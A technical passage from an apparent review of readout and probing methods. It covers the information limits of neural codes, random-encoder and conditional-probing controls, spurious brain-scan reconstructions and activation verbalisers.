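Code A gives the better reconstruction, but code B holds more than twice as much information. The low-variance component barely affects the pooled error, yet every component contributes ½ log₂(1/r) bits of information, whatever its variance. Code A is therefore the better choice for rebuilding the target, but a reader who wants to know what the encoder discarded needs the information in bits or the separate error for each component.

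Spiridonov and colleagues checked how often this happens, using cases where they could calculate the information exactly. They began with the 512 possible black-and-white image patches of three by three pixels and encoders with 2 to 12 outputs. Across all encoders, the rank correlation between R² and the information kept was 0.85 for linear readouts, 0.90 for readouts with an added hidden layer and 0.97 for the best possible readout.

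These correlations somewhat overstate how closely R² tracks information, because the encoders differed in width and noise level, and a wide code with little noise does better on both measures. Readout studies usually compare encoders of the same shape. When Spiridonov and colleagues compared pairs with the same width, noise and activation function, the more informative encoder almost always had the higher R² if one had been trained for reconstruction and the other was random. If one had been trained to predict a label, the more informative encoder had the higher R² in only 68% of pairs with the linear readout, 77% with the larger readout and 90% with the best possible one, compared with 50% expected by chance.

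They also used normally distributed patches with the same covariances as the inputs of four layers in a real image network. The 206 bits for trained filters and 261 for random ones come from this test, at the lowest noise level. R² and information ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. Reversals were most common, at 13 of 15 comparisons, between ordinary random filters and random filters given the trained filters' singular values, which set how strongly a layer amplifies different directions. Since the four noise levels within a layer gave similar results, these counts represent at most four independent cases. That is enough to show that reversals occur with realistic covariances, but not how common reversals are across networks.

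### Infinite information in noiseless codes

In both tests, Spiridonov and colleagues added noise to the code before calculating the information. Without the noise, nearly every encoder would have given each of the 512 patches its own code and so kept all the information.

The problem is worse for a continuous source. Suppose the code is z = x/1000. If we divide the range of x into n equally likely intervals, we can always tell from z which one contains x, which gives us log₂ n bits. Nothing limits n, so the mutual information is infinite, no matter how small the numbers in the code are. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for any continuously distributed output that is a continuous function of the input on at least some region, which covers most deep networks. The output does have to vary continuously. Alemi and Fischer show that the sign of x, which is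 also a noiseless function of x, carries exactly 1 bit. The function doesn't have to be invertible, although they say it does. For example, z = |x| gives x and −x the same code and still carries infinitely many bits.

Other sources can act as noise. If z = x₁ + x₂, with two independent standard normal sources, a readout can recover each source with r = 0.5, and the code holds exactly half a bit about each. The code holds infinitely many bits about the pair, because anyone who knew z and learned x₁ could calculate x₂ to any precision.

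Computers round numbers, so a real code can hold only a finite amount of information. Alemi and Fischer calculated that a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 holds 26 bits when stored in the usual 32-bit format. This limit is far above what most readouts recover, and it depends on the storage format, not on what the encoder learned.

Treating the data set as the full set of possible inputs doesn't help either. If 500 cups have 500 different codes, the information between cup and code is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, whether the encoder is good or useless. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review by Bernhard Geiger, therefore calls estimating the information between the input and a layer of a noiseless network "problematic, if not futile".

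Many researchers sorted each unit's values into bins afterwards and calculated the information from the bins, so the result depends on the choice of bins. A layer with d units and m bins per unit can show at most d × log₂ m bits, and if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of codes, the estimate drops to nearly zero. This dependence on binning contributed to a long dispute about whether networks compress their input during training. One group used 30 bins and saw compression, while another used a different activation function and 100 bins and did not.

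Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, settled part of the question by rounding the units' outputs inside the network during training. The next layer received the rounded values, which made it possible to calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in all their experiments. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one, and it did so with the tanh activation function but not with ReLU.

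Adding noise of a stated size is the other way to get a finite number. For a code of k independent normal components with variance 1 and added normal noise of variance s², Fertig, Arbabi and Alemi (2018), in *β-VAEs can retain label information even at high compression*, give the information as

(k/2) × log₂(1 + 1/s²).

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits per component, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 leaves 6.6 bits. The noise has to be stated relative to the spread of the code, since multiplying all the encoder's outputs by a thousand would otherwise make the noise negligible.

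Fertig and colleagues mainly studied variational autoencoders, whose encoders add noise in normal operation. The information in such a code can be bounded from above as well as from below. A code that kept about 17 of the estimated 80 nats of information in a picture of a handwritten digit generally kept nearly all the information about which digit it was. No such statement can be made about a noiseless code, but the minimum ½ log₂(1/r) holds with or without noise.

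### Does a narrow code have to lose information?

If one real number can hold unlimited information, the number of components in a code does not limit how much information the code can hold. Wilmot and colleagues treat it as a limit in their continuity argument, which assumes that a continuous function cannot have an output of higher dimension than its input. On that premise, a decoder could never cover all the data from a code with fewer than d_min components.

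In 1890 Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, so a single number can specify any point in that square. Such a curve must pass through some points more than once, because no continuous function maps a line one to one onto a square.

The conclusion still holds for the networks in the study. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the decoder can produce only a chain of straight segments from a one-component code. This chain has no area and misses almost every point of the square, so some loss is certain. The dimensions alone don't determine how large that loss must be.

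Suppose a code with one component, t, represents two independent sources, u₁ and u₂, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The decoder estimates u₁ as t and u₂ as a zigzag function of t that runs between 0 and 1 a hundred times. As t varies, these estimates trace a curve that crosses the unit square in 100 steep strokes, each in a vertical strip 0.01 wide. To encode a point (u₁, u₂), the encoder finds the stroke in the same strip as the point and chooses the t at which that stroke's height equals u₂. The decoder then recovers u₂ exactly and u₁ to within 0.01, which gives r = 0.0002 for u₁. Adding more strokes makes the error as small as we like.

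This encoder's output jumps when a point moves from one strip to the next. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump exactly, but it can approximate it with a very steep slope. Only points in the thin zone around the slope are encoded badly, and a steeper slope makes that zone thinner, so the average error can still be made arbitrarily small.

Bailey and Telgarsky (2018), in *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, used zigzag functions of this type to analyse networks that generate data from random numbers. They showed that a ReLU network can approximate a uniform distribution over a square or a higher-dimensional cube from a single uniform random number, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. They also proved that no ReLU network of the same size can do much better, because the number of linear pieces limits how closely the network's output curve can fill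 the space. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the construction to much more general distributions. Both papers cover only the decoder, since a generator never has to find the code for a given point.

The number of pieces also shows when the width of the code matters in practice. The decoders of Wilmot and colleagues had two hidden layers of 200 units, so from a one-component code they could produce a curve of at most 201 × 201 = 40,401 segments. That is enough for a dense curve when there are two sources, but with twelve, the segments would have to form a grid over the eleven remaining directions, with only two or three lines in each (the eleventh root of 40,401 is 2.6). A small network with many sources and few components is therefore limited as much by its own size as by the width of the code.

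Two bits per source are enough to store a standard normal number with r = 0.12, so twelve sources need 24 bits and fit in one 32-bit number. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a code because it requires extremely steep functions. In the zigzag code, for example, a change of 0.01 in t can move the estimate of u₂ from one end of its range to the other. The losses that Wilmot and colleagues measured below d_min are real, but they reflect what training found with networks of that size. For the bottleneck to impose a definite limit in bits, an experimenter has to add noise to the code or round it.

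### What a finite sample can certify

A method that estimates information from examples alone, without assumptions about where they come from, runs into a further limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N examples and returns a lower bound which is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. They prove that, with at least 96% probability, the value it returns is no larger than

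2 ln N + 5 nats.

For a million examples, this is 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying the trained filters' 206 bits this way would take about 10³⁰ examples.

We can't tell from a sample how many rare values it has missed. If N examples are all different, they may come from a practically endless supply of values or from a supply of only a few times N², in which repeats would also be unlikely. The entropy of the smaller supply is only about 2 ln N, so a lower bound on entropy that has to be correct in every case can't be much higher than that. The same limit applies to mutual information, because the information in a code about x can't exceed the entropy of x.

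The difficulty thus lies in the unknown entropy of the source, not in the readout. McAllester and Stratos show that a log loss can be measured accurately from a modest sample if it has a maximum F. With 95% confidence, the measured average is within

F × √(ln 40 / 2N)

of the true one. With 10,000 test examples and a maximum loss of 20 bits, the margin is 0.27 bits, however large the information is. Artificial sources avoid the limit for this reason. Their entropy is known because the experimenter chose the distribution, so only the log loss has to be estimated.

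For real data, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the entropy too, by training one model to predict x without the code and another to predict it with the code, then subtracting the second model's log loss from the first's. Both losses are too high by unknown amounts, so the difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound, though it can still be accurate. In a test with normally distributed data and a true value of 106.3 nats, the estimate was 104.2, while six methods that maximise a lower bound gave between 5 and 62. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings with knowledge of the true value, so these are best cases. On real text, the method's estimates of shared information were 120 bits for related news articles and 55 for sentences and their translations. For randomly paired texts, where the answer should be zero, it gave about −2.5 bits, which gives some idea of how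 far off such an estimate can be.

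## Checking what the encoder's training contributed and which source was stored

A low error on new cups shows that the code contains information about their height. It doesn't show that training put the information there, because an untrained encoder may keep it too. It also doesn't show that the code stores the height itself, because a readout can estimate height from anything that varies with it, such as volume.

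### What an untrained encoder keeps

The random-encoder control repeats the test on a network of the same shape whose weights still have their random starting values. A new readout learns to recover the same targets from that network's codes.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports this control on SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients. From its codes for 32,054 molecules, linear readouts recovered molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and a standard drug-likeness score with an R² of 0.586. Readouts trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so memorisation did not explain these results. But on codes from an untrained network, the readouts came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every property, with an R² of 0.581 for drug-likeness. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the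 trained version can generate good molecules, but these readouts did not detect the change.

If a code consists of random weighted sums of its inputs and has at least as many components as there are inputs, a linear readout can almost always recover the inputs exactly. A code with fewer components keeps a random part of the input. With n independent inputs of equal variance and d code components, a linear readout recovers on average d/n of the variance, so six components for twelve inputs give r = 0.5.

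Activation functions make these sums nonlinear, but a wide layer computes so many different nonlinear functions of the input that a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses the theory of random features to show that the best linear readout from a random network can have arbitrarily small error if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, two sources passed through fixed random cosine functions and then an untrained ReLU network. At a width of about 100, linear readouts recovered both sources almost perfectly, as well as they did from a trained network.

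Wilmot and colleagues didn't test a random encoder, and that test could have affected their main finding. Their shared sources reach the encoder through both senses, so even random weights pick them up twice. In a linear version of their default setting, a random code with one component would let a readout recover about 12% of the variance of each shared source and about 7% of each exclusive one. Part of the preference for shared sources would therefore appear without training. The difference in recovery between shared and exclusive sources is evidence of what the autoencoder learned only to the extent that it exceeds the difference for a random encoder.

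### Making the comparison fair

Readout settings should be tuned separately for each encoder, because settings that suit the trained code may not suit the random one. Kutluozen and colleagues used linear readouts to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the codes of DINOv3, an image model. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for a random one. Both readouts had the same fixed penalty on large weights, but the random code's components varied less, so its readout needed larger weights. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random score to 0.66 and roughly halved the apparent contribution of training.

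Comparing against one random encoder is also not enough. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave language models sensor recordings as digits and as plots. Linear readouts from three trained models classified the recordings with average F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.611, 0.649 and 0.672, but the same models scored only 0.150 to 0.261 when they had to answer in words. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that prompting underestimates what the models represent. However, a model with random weights scored 0.583, so most of the advantage over prompting comes from training a readout on a rich code, whatever the model has learned. With plots alone, the random model did no better than always naming the most common class (0.172), while one trained model reached 0.678.

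Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge using a single random model, as do A S and colleagues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a significance test against randomised networks. If k of B random encoders score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random encoders. The paper also suggests randomising single blocks or using partly trained versions of the network, which can help show where in the network and when in training the difference arises.

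### When training lowers the score

Spiridonov and colleagues applied the random-encoder control to one layer at a time. They tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and four trained on the smaller CIFAR collections. They randomized only the weights of the layer under study, so the patches entering it still came from the trained network.

Averaged over layers, the R² for trained filters minus the R² for random filters ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The difference was negative in 10 of 13 networks, so random filters usually preserved a layer's input slightly better than trained ones. Three of these ten differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which is within the uncertainty from the choice of readout. Averaging over layers can also hide large opposite effects. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in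 the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in the layers with larger filters.

To find out what produces these differences, Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property at a time from the trained weights to random ones. A weight matrix maps certain directions in its input to directions in its output and scales each by some factor. The singular vectors are the input and output directions, and the singular values are the factors.

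| Property copied from the trained weights | Change in R² compared with random weights | Networks showing this change |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | increase | 11 of 13 |
| Singular values | decrease | 13 of 13 |
| How often each unit is active | decrease | 13 of 13 |
| Scale and shift of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values | decrease | 9 of 10 |

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever it is inactive, so a unit that is inactive for more patches distinguishes fewer of them. Opposing effects can cancel. In ResNet50, the singular vectors added 0.035, while the singular values and the activity pattern subtracted 0.021 and 0.022. The net effect of training was −0.003, although training had changed the layers considerably. No single property accounted for the difference in all networks, and copying one property at a time doesn't show how the properties interact.

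How much a layer compresses predicts its R² better than its shape does. Spiridonov and colleagues count the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divide by the number of output channels:

effective compression = k₉₈ / C_out.

Four layers of ResNet50 each have 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs, but their R² values are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression is 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 respectively, so the second layer's R² is higher because it receives less varied patches. Within networks, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Layers with effective compression below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth.

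Differences in a layer's input can look like differences in what it learned. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The gap therefore comes from the layers' inputs, which depend on the training of earlier layers, and is not evidence that the layers' own weights discard more after training on more classes.

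### Comparing with a reference autoencoder

Blur in a reconstruction can come from the encoder or the readout, and comparison with a random encoder can't show which. To separate the two, Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, use a method called ClaDec, which trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from one layer of a frozen image classifier. For comparison, they train an autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder is trained only for reconstruction. They attribute a flaw to the classifier only if the autoencoder's pictures don't share it.

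The classifier for small pictures of clothing has ten numbers in its last layer, one per class. The reconstruction error from this layer was 28.6, compared with 8.5 for the reference autoencoder, so ten numbers can hold much more of a picture than the classifier kept. Two layers earlier, the errors were 4.56 and 3.63. Another two layers earlier, they were 1.93 and 1.87, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

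Reconstructions of handbags from the reference autoencoder preserved the shade of grey, while those from the classifier's layer showed a typical handbag shape in the wrong shade. Neither reproduced fine textures, so the missing textures can't be attributed to the classifier's training, although the classifier may have discarded them too.

Despite its larger total error, the classifier kept more about the type of clothing than the reference autoencoder did. Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the rebuilt pictures. Those trained on pictures from the last layer of the original classifier reached 89% accuracy, compared with 83% for those trained on the autoencoder's pictures, which were closer to the originals.

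### A readout that borrows from another source

Suppose the height a and the volume b of the shop's cups, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The code stores only the height, z = a. A readout trained to predict volume learns

b̂ = 0.9a,

and its normalised error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The shop might conclude that the encoder stores volume. For these cups, the code does contain at least 1.2 bits of information about volume, but only because height does.

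Now the shop tests the same readout on a new collection, in which height and volume are independent. The error becomes

r = average of (b − 0.9a)² = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81,

which is much worse than chance, because the readout still relies on a relation that no longer holds. A readout retrained on the new collection finds nothing useful in the code, answers 0 every time and scores 1.0.

Testing both readouts is worthwhile because they answer different questions, as a third code illustrates:

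| What the code stores | Original cups | New cups, same readout | New cups, retrained readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 0.19 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Volume only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Height exactly, volume with added noise of variance 1 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

For the code with noisy volume, the original readout mostly uses height, which was the more reliable clue. It therefore fails on the new cups, even though the code holds separate information about volume that only retraining reveals.

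The encoder may also work poorly on the new cups, because its training included no such shapes. To check this, the shop can test a height readout on the same cups. If height is still easy to recover, the encoder is probably working normally. If the shop can't get new cups, it can select old ones of nearly equal height and score the volume readout against the variance of volume within that group. A code that stores only height then scores about 1.

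In Wilmot and colleagues' robot data, the joint angles determine the end effector's position, so a low error for the right end effector is not evidence that the code stores its position separately. Their artificial sources avoid this problem because they are independent.

An arm with seven joints can usually reach the same point in many postures, so the location of its end effector doesn't determine the joint angles. If the code for the left arm gives the end effector's location but not the joint positions, as Wilmot's thesis reports, the encoder probably kept something like the arm's visible location rather than its full posture.

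Geometry links a robot's joint angles to the position of its end effector, so new samples from the same robot cannot make the two independent. Changing the robot could, for example by lengthening its forearm. The same joint angles would then put the end effector in a different place, and a readout that relied on the angles would get its position wrong by a predictable distance.

### Tests under changed conditions

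With real encoders, a change of conditions usually alters more than one correlation. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two visual styles with the same layout of people and animals. They trained readouts on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random model. Training had therefore produced some position signals that survive a change of style.

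The choice of score matters here because correlation ignores scale and R² does not. The codes for the two styles had different scales, so the R² of the transferred readouts fell as low as −58.8. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style, R² was 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the random model. The readouts put the positions in roughly the right order but recovered only a modest share of their variance.

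### Conditional probing

When nobody can remove the correlation from the data, the readout can receive the correlated source as an extra input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one readout on a baseline B together with the code z, and another on B together with zeros in place of the code. The result is the difference in performance:

Perf([B; z]) − Perf([B; 0]).

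With log loss as the measure, this estimates the usable information that the code adds to the baseline,

I_V(z → x | B) = H_V(x | B) − H_V(x | B, z).

The older practice was to test the code and the baseline separately and compute Perf(z) − Perf(B), which penalises a code for lacking what the baseline already provides. Suppose a code stores only the part of a cup's volume that height doesn't explain, b − 0.9a. This code alone gives an R² of 0.19 for volume, while height alone gives 0.81. Separate tests yield 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62, which makes the code look useless. Conditional probing tests the code and height together, then subtracts the result for height alone. This yields 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, all that height leaves unexplained. For a code that stores only height, it correctly yields 0.

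Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to examine parts of speech in language models, using each model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. In ELMo, separate tests gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer had scored better partly because it made the word easier to identify.

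The change was larger in RoBERTa, a model with twelve contextual layers. Separate tests suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly available from the word alone, and that information from the context persists much deeper. Conditional probing did not change the trends across layers for named entities and sentiment.

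The method accounts only for correlated sources that someone has measured and included in B, and only as far as the readout can use them. It also can't separate quantities that determine each other. For example, if the baseline is the joint positions and the readout can calculate the end effector's position from them, adding the code can't improve the readout's estimate of that position.

### Surface features as a baseline

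Often the rival explanation is any simple feature of the input, rather than one particular source. A S and colleagues therefore trained readouts on ordinary chemical descriptors, such as ring counts and molecular fragments, without any network. For drug-likeness, the descriptors' R² was 0.026 higher than that of SynFlowNet's codes. When the test molecules had core structures that were absent from the training set, the descriptors' R² fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the codes' R² barely changed and was now 0.019 higher. A baseline can thus benefit more than the code does from test molecules that nearly duplicate training molecules. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to text, replacing a language model's internal states with weighted counts of sequences of three to five characters.

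Braun studied whether a language model has already seen the questions of a benchmark. A readout is trained to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style. Braun therefore used the strongest available surface classifier as a baseline. It receives word vectors without context, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and probabilities from an unrelated language model.

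Braun found that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the readout's can fail badly. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, the subtraction gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 baseline features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. More features made the baseline classifier harder to train from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the readout looked better by comparison.

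Braun's alternative compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer, so the baseline cancels out, and corrects for the pattern found between two groups of unseen questions. This worked in simulations, but on real models the correction varied more than the chance fluctuations it was tested against. Including that variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about whether the model had seen the questions.

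### Choosing among the controls

A control rules out a rival explanation only if the result survives it.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several random encoders | The architecture and the input alone produce the score | Whether the trained and random codes hold the same part of the target |
| One trained property on random weights | That property has no effect by itself | How it interacts with other properties in the trained network |
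| Reference autoencoder | The code's width or the decoder's design forced the loss | Whether a better readout would recover more from the encoder's code |
| Readout on surface features | The chosen simple features explain the score | Features that nobody included, and a baseline weakened by too little data |
| Same readout, correlation removed | The readout depends on the correlated source | If the readout fails, whether the code also holds the target |
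| Retrained readout, correlation removed | The code holds only the correlated source | Whether the encoder treats the new inputs as it treats its usual ones |
| Conditional probing | The measured baseline explains everything the readout recovers | Correlated sources missing from the baseline |

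## When the readout fills in details from its own knowledge

Random encoders and surface baselines test how much of a result came from something other than the encoder's training. If the readout generates pictures or sentences, part of the result can also come from the readout itself. It has learned what its targets usually look like, which researchers call its prior, so it can produce a convincing picture or sentence from very little information in the code.

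### Blurred averages and sharp guesses

The short-or-tall code leaves two possible heights for every cup. For a short cup, a readout trained on squared error answers 8 centimetres, the average of 7 and 9. A generative readout, trained to produce realistic cups, never answers 8 because no cup in its training data had that height. It draws 7 or 9 at random. Half of its answers are exactly right and half are off by 2, so its mean squared error is 2, twice that of the averaging readout. The same doubling occurs for any readout that draws its answer x′ from the correct distribution given the code:

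average of (x − x′)² = 2 × average of Var(x | z).

The generated answer looks more informative because it names one of four heights, which takes 2 bits, but only 1 of those bits came from the code.

The difference between recovered and invented details is easier to overlook in pictures. If the code doesn't determine the pattern on a cup, a readout trained with squared error blurs that area, which shows where information is missing. An image generator instead produces a plausible pattern with crisp edges, and nothing in the picture shows that the pattern was invented. Some invented details will also be correct. For example, most of the shop's cups are white, so a generator that paints every cup white is right about most of them.

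Nash and colleagues drew several pictures from the same code, which reveals some of the details the generator invented. The code can't have determined a detail that changes between pictures. A detail that stays the same could have come from either the code or the generator. For example, if all the training cups had handles, the generator will draw a handle every time, even if the code contains no information about handles.

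### A floor, a ceiling and a sweep

Researchers face this problem when they turn brain scans into pictures of what a person was looking at. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for measuring how much such a method relies on the scans. One method tested there, Brain-Diffuser, starts from about 14,000 measurements of activity in the brain's visual areas, taken while a volunteer looked at a photograph. Linear regressions convert these into latent features. Some describe the rough layout of the photograph, and others come from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. One generator makes a coarse image from the layout features. A diffusion model, which has learned to produce natural-looking photographs, then refines it using the CLIP features.

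Mayo and colleagues establish a floor for the score by replacing the scans with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, repeating the training and scoring the resulting pictures. For the ceiling, they skip the regressions and give the generators the true latent features of the photograph. Between these two, they pass the scans through a linear layer with only L outputs, which they train together with the regressions, and plot the score as L varies.

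| Measure of similarity to the photograph | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the original score at L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a perceptual measure | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Fifty numbers thus gave most or all of the performance achieved with 14,000. These 50 were partly redundant, since about 16 principal components explained 95% of their variance, compared with 2,257 for the scans.

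The floors and ceilings are just as useful as the sweep. A CLIP similarity of 0.68 sounds like 77% of the best attainable score, but it lies only halfway between floor and ceiling:

(0.68 − 0.48) / (0.88 − 0.48) = 0.5.

Even perfect features would give an SSIM of only 0.30, so matching the original score on this measure is no great achievement.

One number can in principle hold unlimited information, as the zigzag code showed, but a linear layer cannot construct such a code, so a small L does restrict how much information passes through. The sweep measures how much of the information in the scans this method uses. The scans may contain much more, which a better method might extract. Mayo and colleagues would like to see methods that reach full performance only at large widths, because that would show that the methods depend on the brain data.

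A readout that produces text can be fluent even when it receives almost no information from the brain. Mayo and colleagues applied the same sweep to a method that turns brain scans into text, using the language model GPT to propose the next words. Given a single number from the scans, the method produced a fluent story about somebody who ran to the bathroom and threw up. The volunteer had heard about two people new to a neighbourhood in Florida, one of whom had a job washing dogs. With all the scans, the output mentioned university and moving from one place to another, but the scores for text stayed close to those for random input. A sweep can reveal little when the full method performs barely better than that.

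### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined Brain-Diffuser and a similar method by Takagi and Nishimoto. They tested the second method on input that could not contain the answer, which they made by shuffling each measurement separately across the scans for the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images for each photograph and presented the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with the shuffled scans and also got convincing pictures.

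Picking the best of five outputs lets information about the target reach the result by a second path, as the file name containing a catalogue number did. The choice can add at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, per picture. This is often enough to find a match because the method's outputs vary so little, though it would not be enough among all possible photographs. The photographs come from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues found that they form only about 40 clusters, and that a single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", describes most of these clusters. The test photographs belong to the same clusters as the training photographs.

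Linear regression makes this lack of variety worse. For a new scan, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the N training targets,

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

and the scan determines only the weights. Suppose every tall cup in the training set is red and every short one blue. If we write tall and red as +1 and short and blue as −1, the training targets are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every weighted sum of these has two equal components, so no scan can make the readout predict a tall blue cup, (1, −1). A meaningless scan also gives a point on this line, which a generator can turn into a perfectly ordinary cup. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. Real clusters have some internal spread, so the collapse is rarely as complete as in this example.

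In the simulations, a readout trained on a few clusters never recognised a new one, however many examples it had. With enough clusters, it recognised new ones as well as old ones, and the number of clusters it needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Varied training data can therefore prevent the collapse without covering every possible combination.

The real data behaved like the simulations with few clusters. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from training, such as all the skiing photographs, the readout often assigned none of that cluster's test photographs to the right cluster. When they tried both methods on a second dataset, whose test categories do not occur in training, the pictures looked realistic but were wrong, even when the volunteer had seen a simple geometric shape. An older method without a text-guided generator reconstructed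 the same images fairly faithfully, so poor scans can't explain the failure.

### How much a convincing output proves

In *Phantom Evidence* (2026), Kamitani and Shirakawa turn these findings into a general argument. Let T mean that the output really carries information from the brain about the target, and C that it passes some test, such as looking realistic. Observing C multiplies the odds of T by the likelihood ratio

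Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | not T).

Even if a readout is very likely to produce a convincing output when the code retains the target information, that output is weak evidence of retention if the readout often produces one when the information is absent.

In an example with assumed numbers, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, so the likelihood ratio Λ is 1.06. A realistic output would move someone from 50% confidence that the reconstruction is genuine to 51%. A harder test is to match the output to one of 100 candidate photographs. If genuine reconstructions match the right photograph 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, Λ is 90, and a correct match would move the same person from 50% to 99%.

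The title refers to the gap between the evidence people perceive and the evidence they have. Somebody who sees a giraffe reproduced from a brain scan thinks of the countless pictures that could have appeared. If the method can produce only 50 kinds of picture, a spurious hit has a probability of 1 in 50. Trying 20 independent analyses and reporting the best raises that probability to

1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰ = 33%,

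and, with a 90% success rate for genuine reconstructions, Λ drops from 45 to 2.7. A control without target information therefore has to go through the whole procedure, including the selection of results.

Identification tests can also mislead. A common version offers only two candidates, the true photograph and one other. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate what a readout would score if it recognised only the category. With k equally common categories, and a probability q of choosing correctly between two of them,

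accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q.

With two categories and q = 1, this is 75%. With 40 categories, like the clusters in the photographs, it is almost 99%, even though the readout can't distinguish one giraffe from another. In a much harder test, the readout's predicted CLIP features had to match the true photograph better than any of 8,859 training photographs, and they almost never did.

A difficult set of candidates can still make for an unfair test. If the 100 candidates are ten photographs from each of ten categories, knowing the category is enough to pick the right one 10% of the time. Λ is therefore 9, not 90, for the claim that the readout recovered details beyond the category. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend that the incorrect candidates come from the target's own category.

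The feature space used for scoring also affects the result. In one reanalysis, pictures made from predicted CLIP features alone looked very different from the targets. They still won about 75% of two-way comparisons based on CLIP features, although their pixel correlation was near chance. The method had optimised the pictures to match the predicted CLIP features, so scoring them with CLIP largely confirmed that the optimisation had worked.

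Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that the reanalysis is an unreviewed preprint to which they contributed, and that they chose their main example from their own earlier work. They also acknowledge that harder tests make genuine reconstructions succeed less often, and that in some fields nobody can build a clean control without the target. The likelihood ratio is standard Bayesian reasoning, and their contribution is to show which of its terms a powerful generator inflates.

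Controls of this kind are not yet routine. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, where there is often no true picture to compare with. They propose a list of ten things to report and a score based on inputs without a brain signal, but neither has been validated. None of the ten studies they examined reported everything on the list in a form that others could fully check.

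### Language models that describe activations

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that receives the internal activations of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. Its prior is everything it learned about language and the world. If the target has just read "United States" and the verbaliser answers "dollar" when asked about the currency, it may have decoded "dollar" from the activations, or it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency from its prior.

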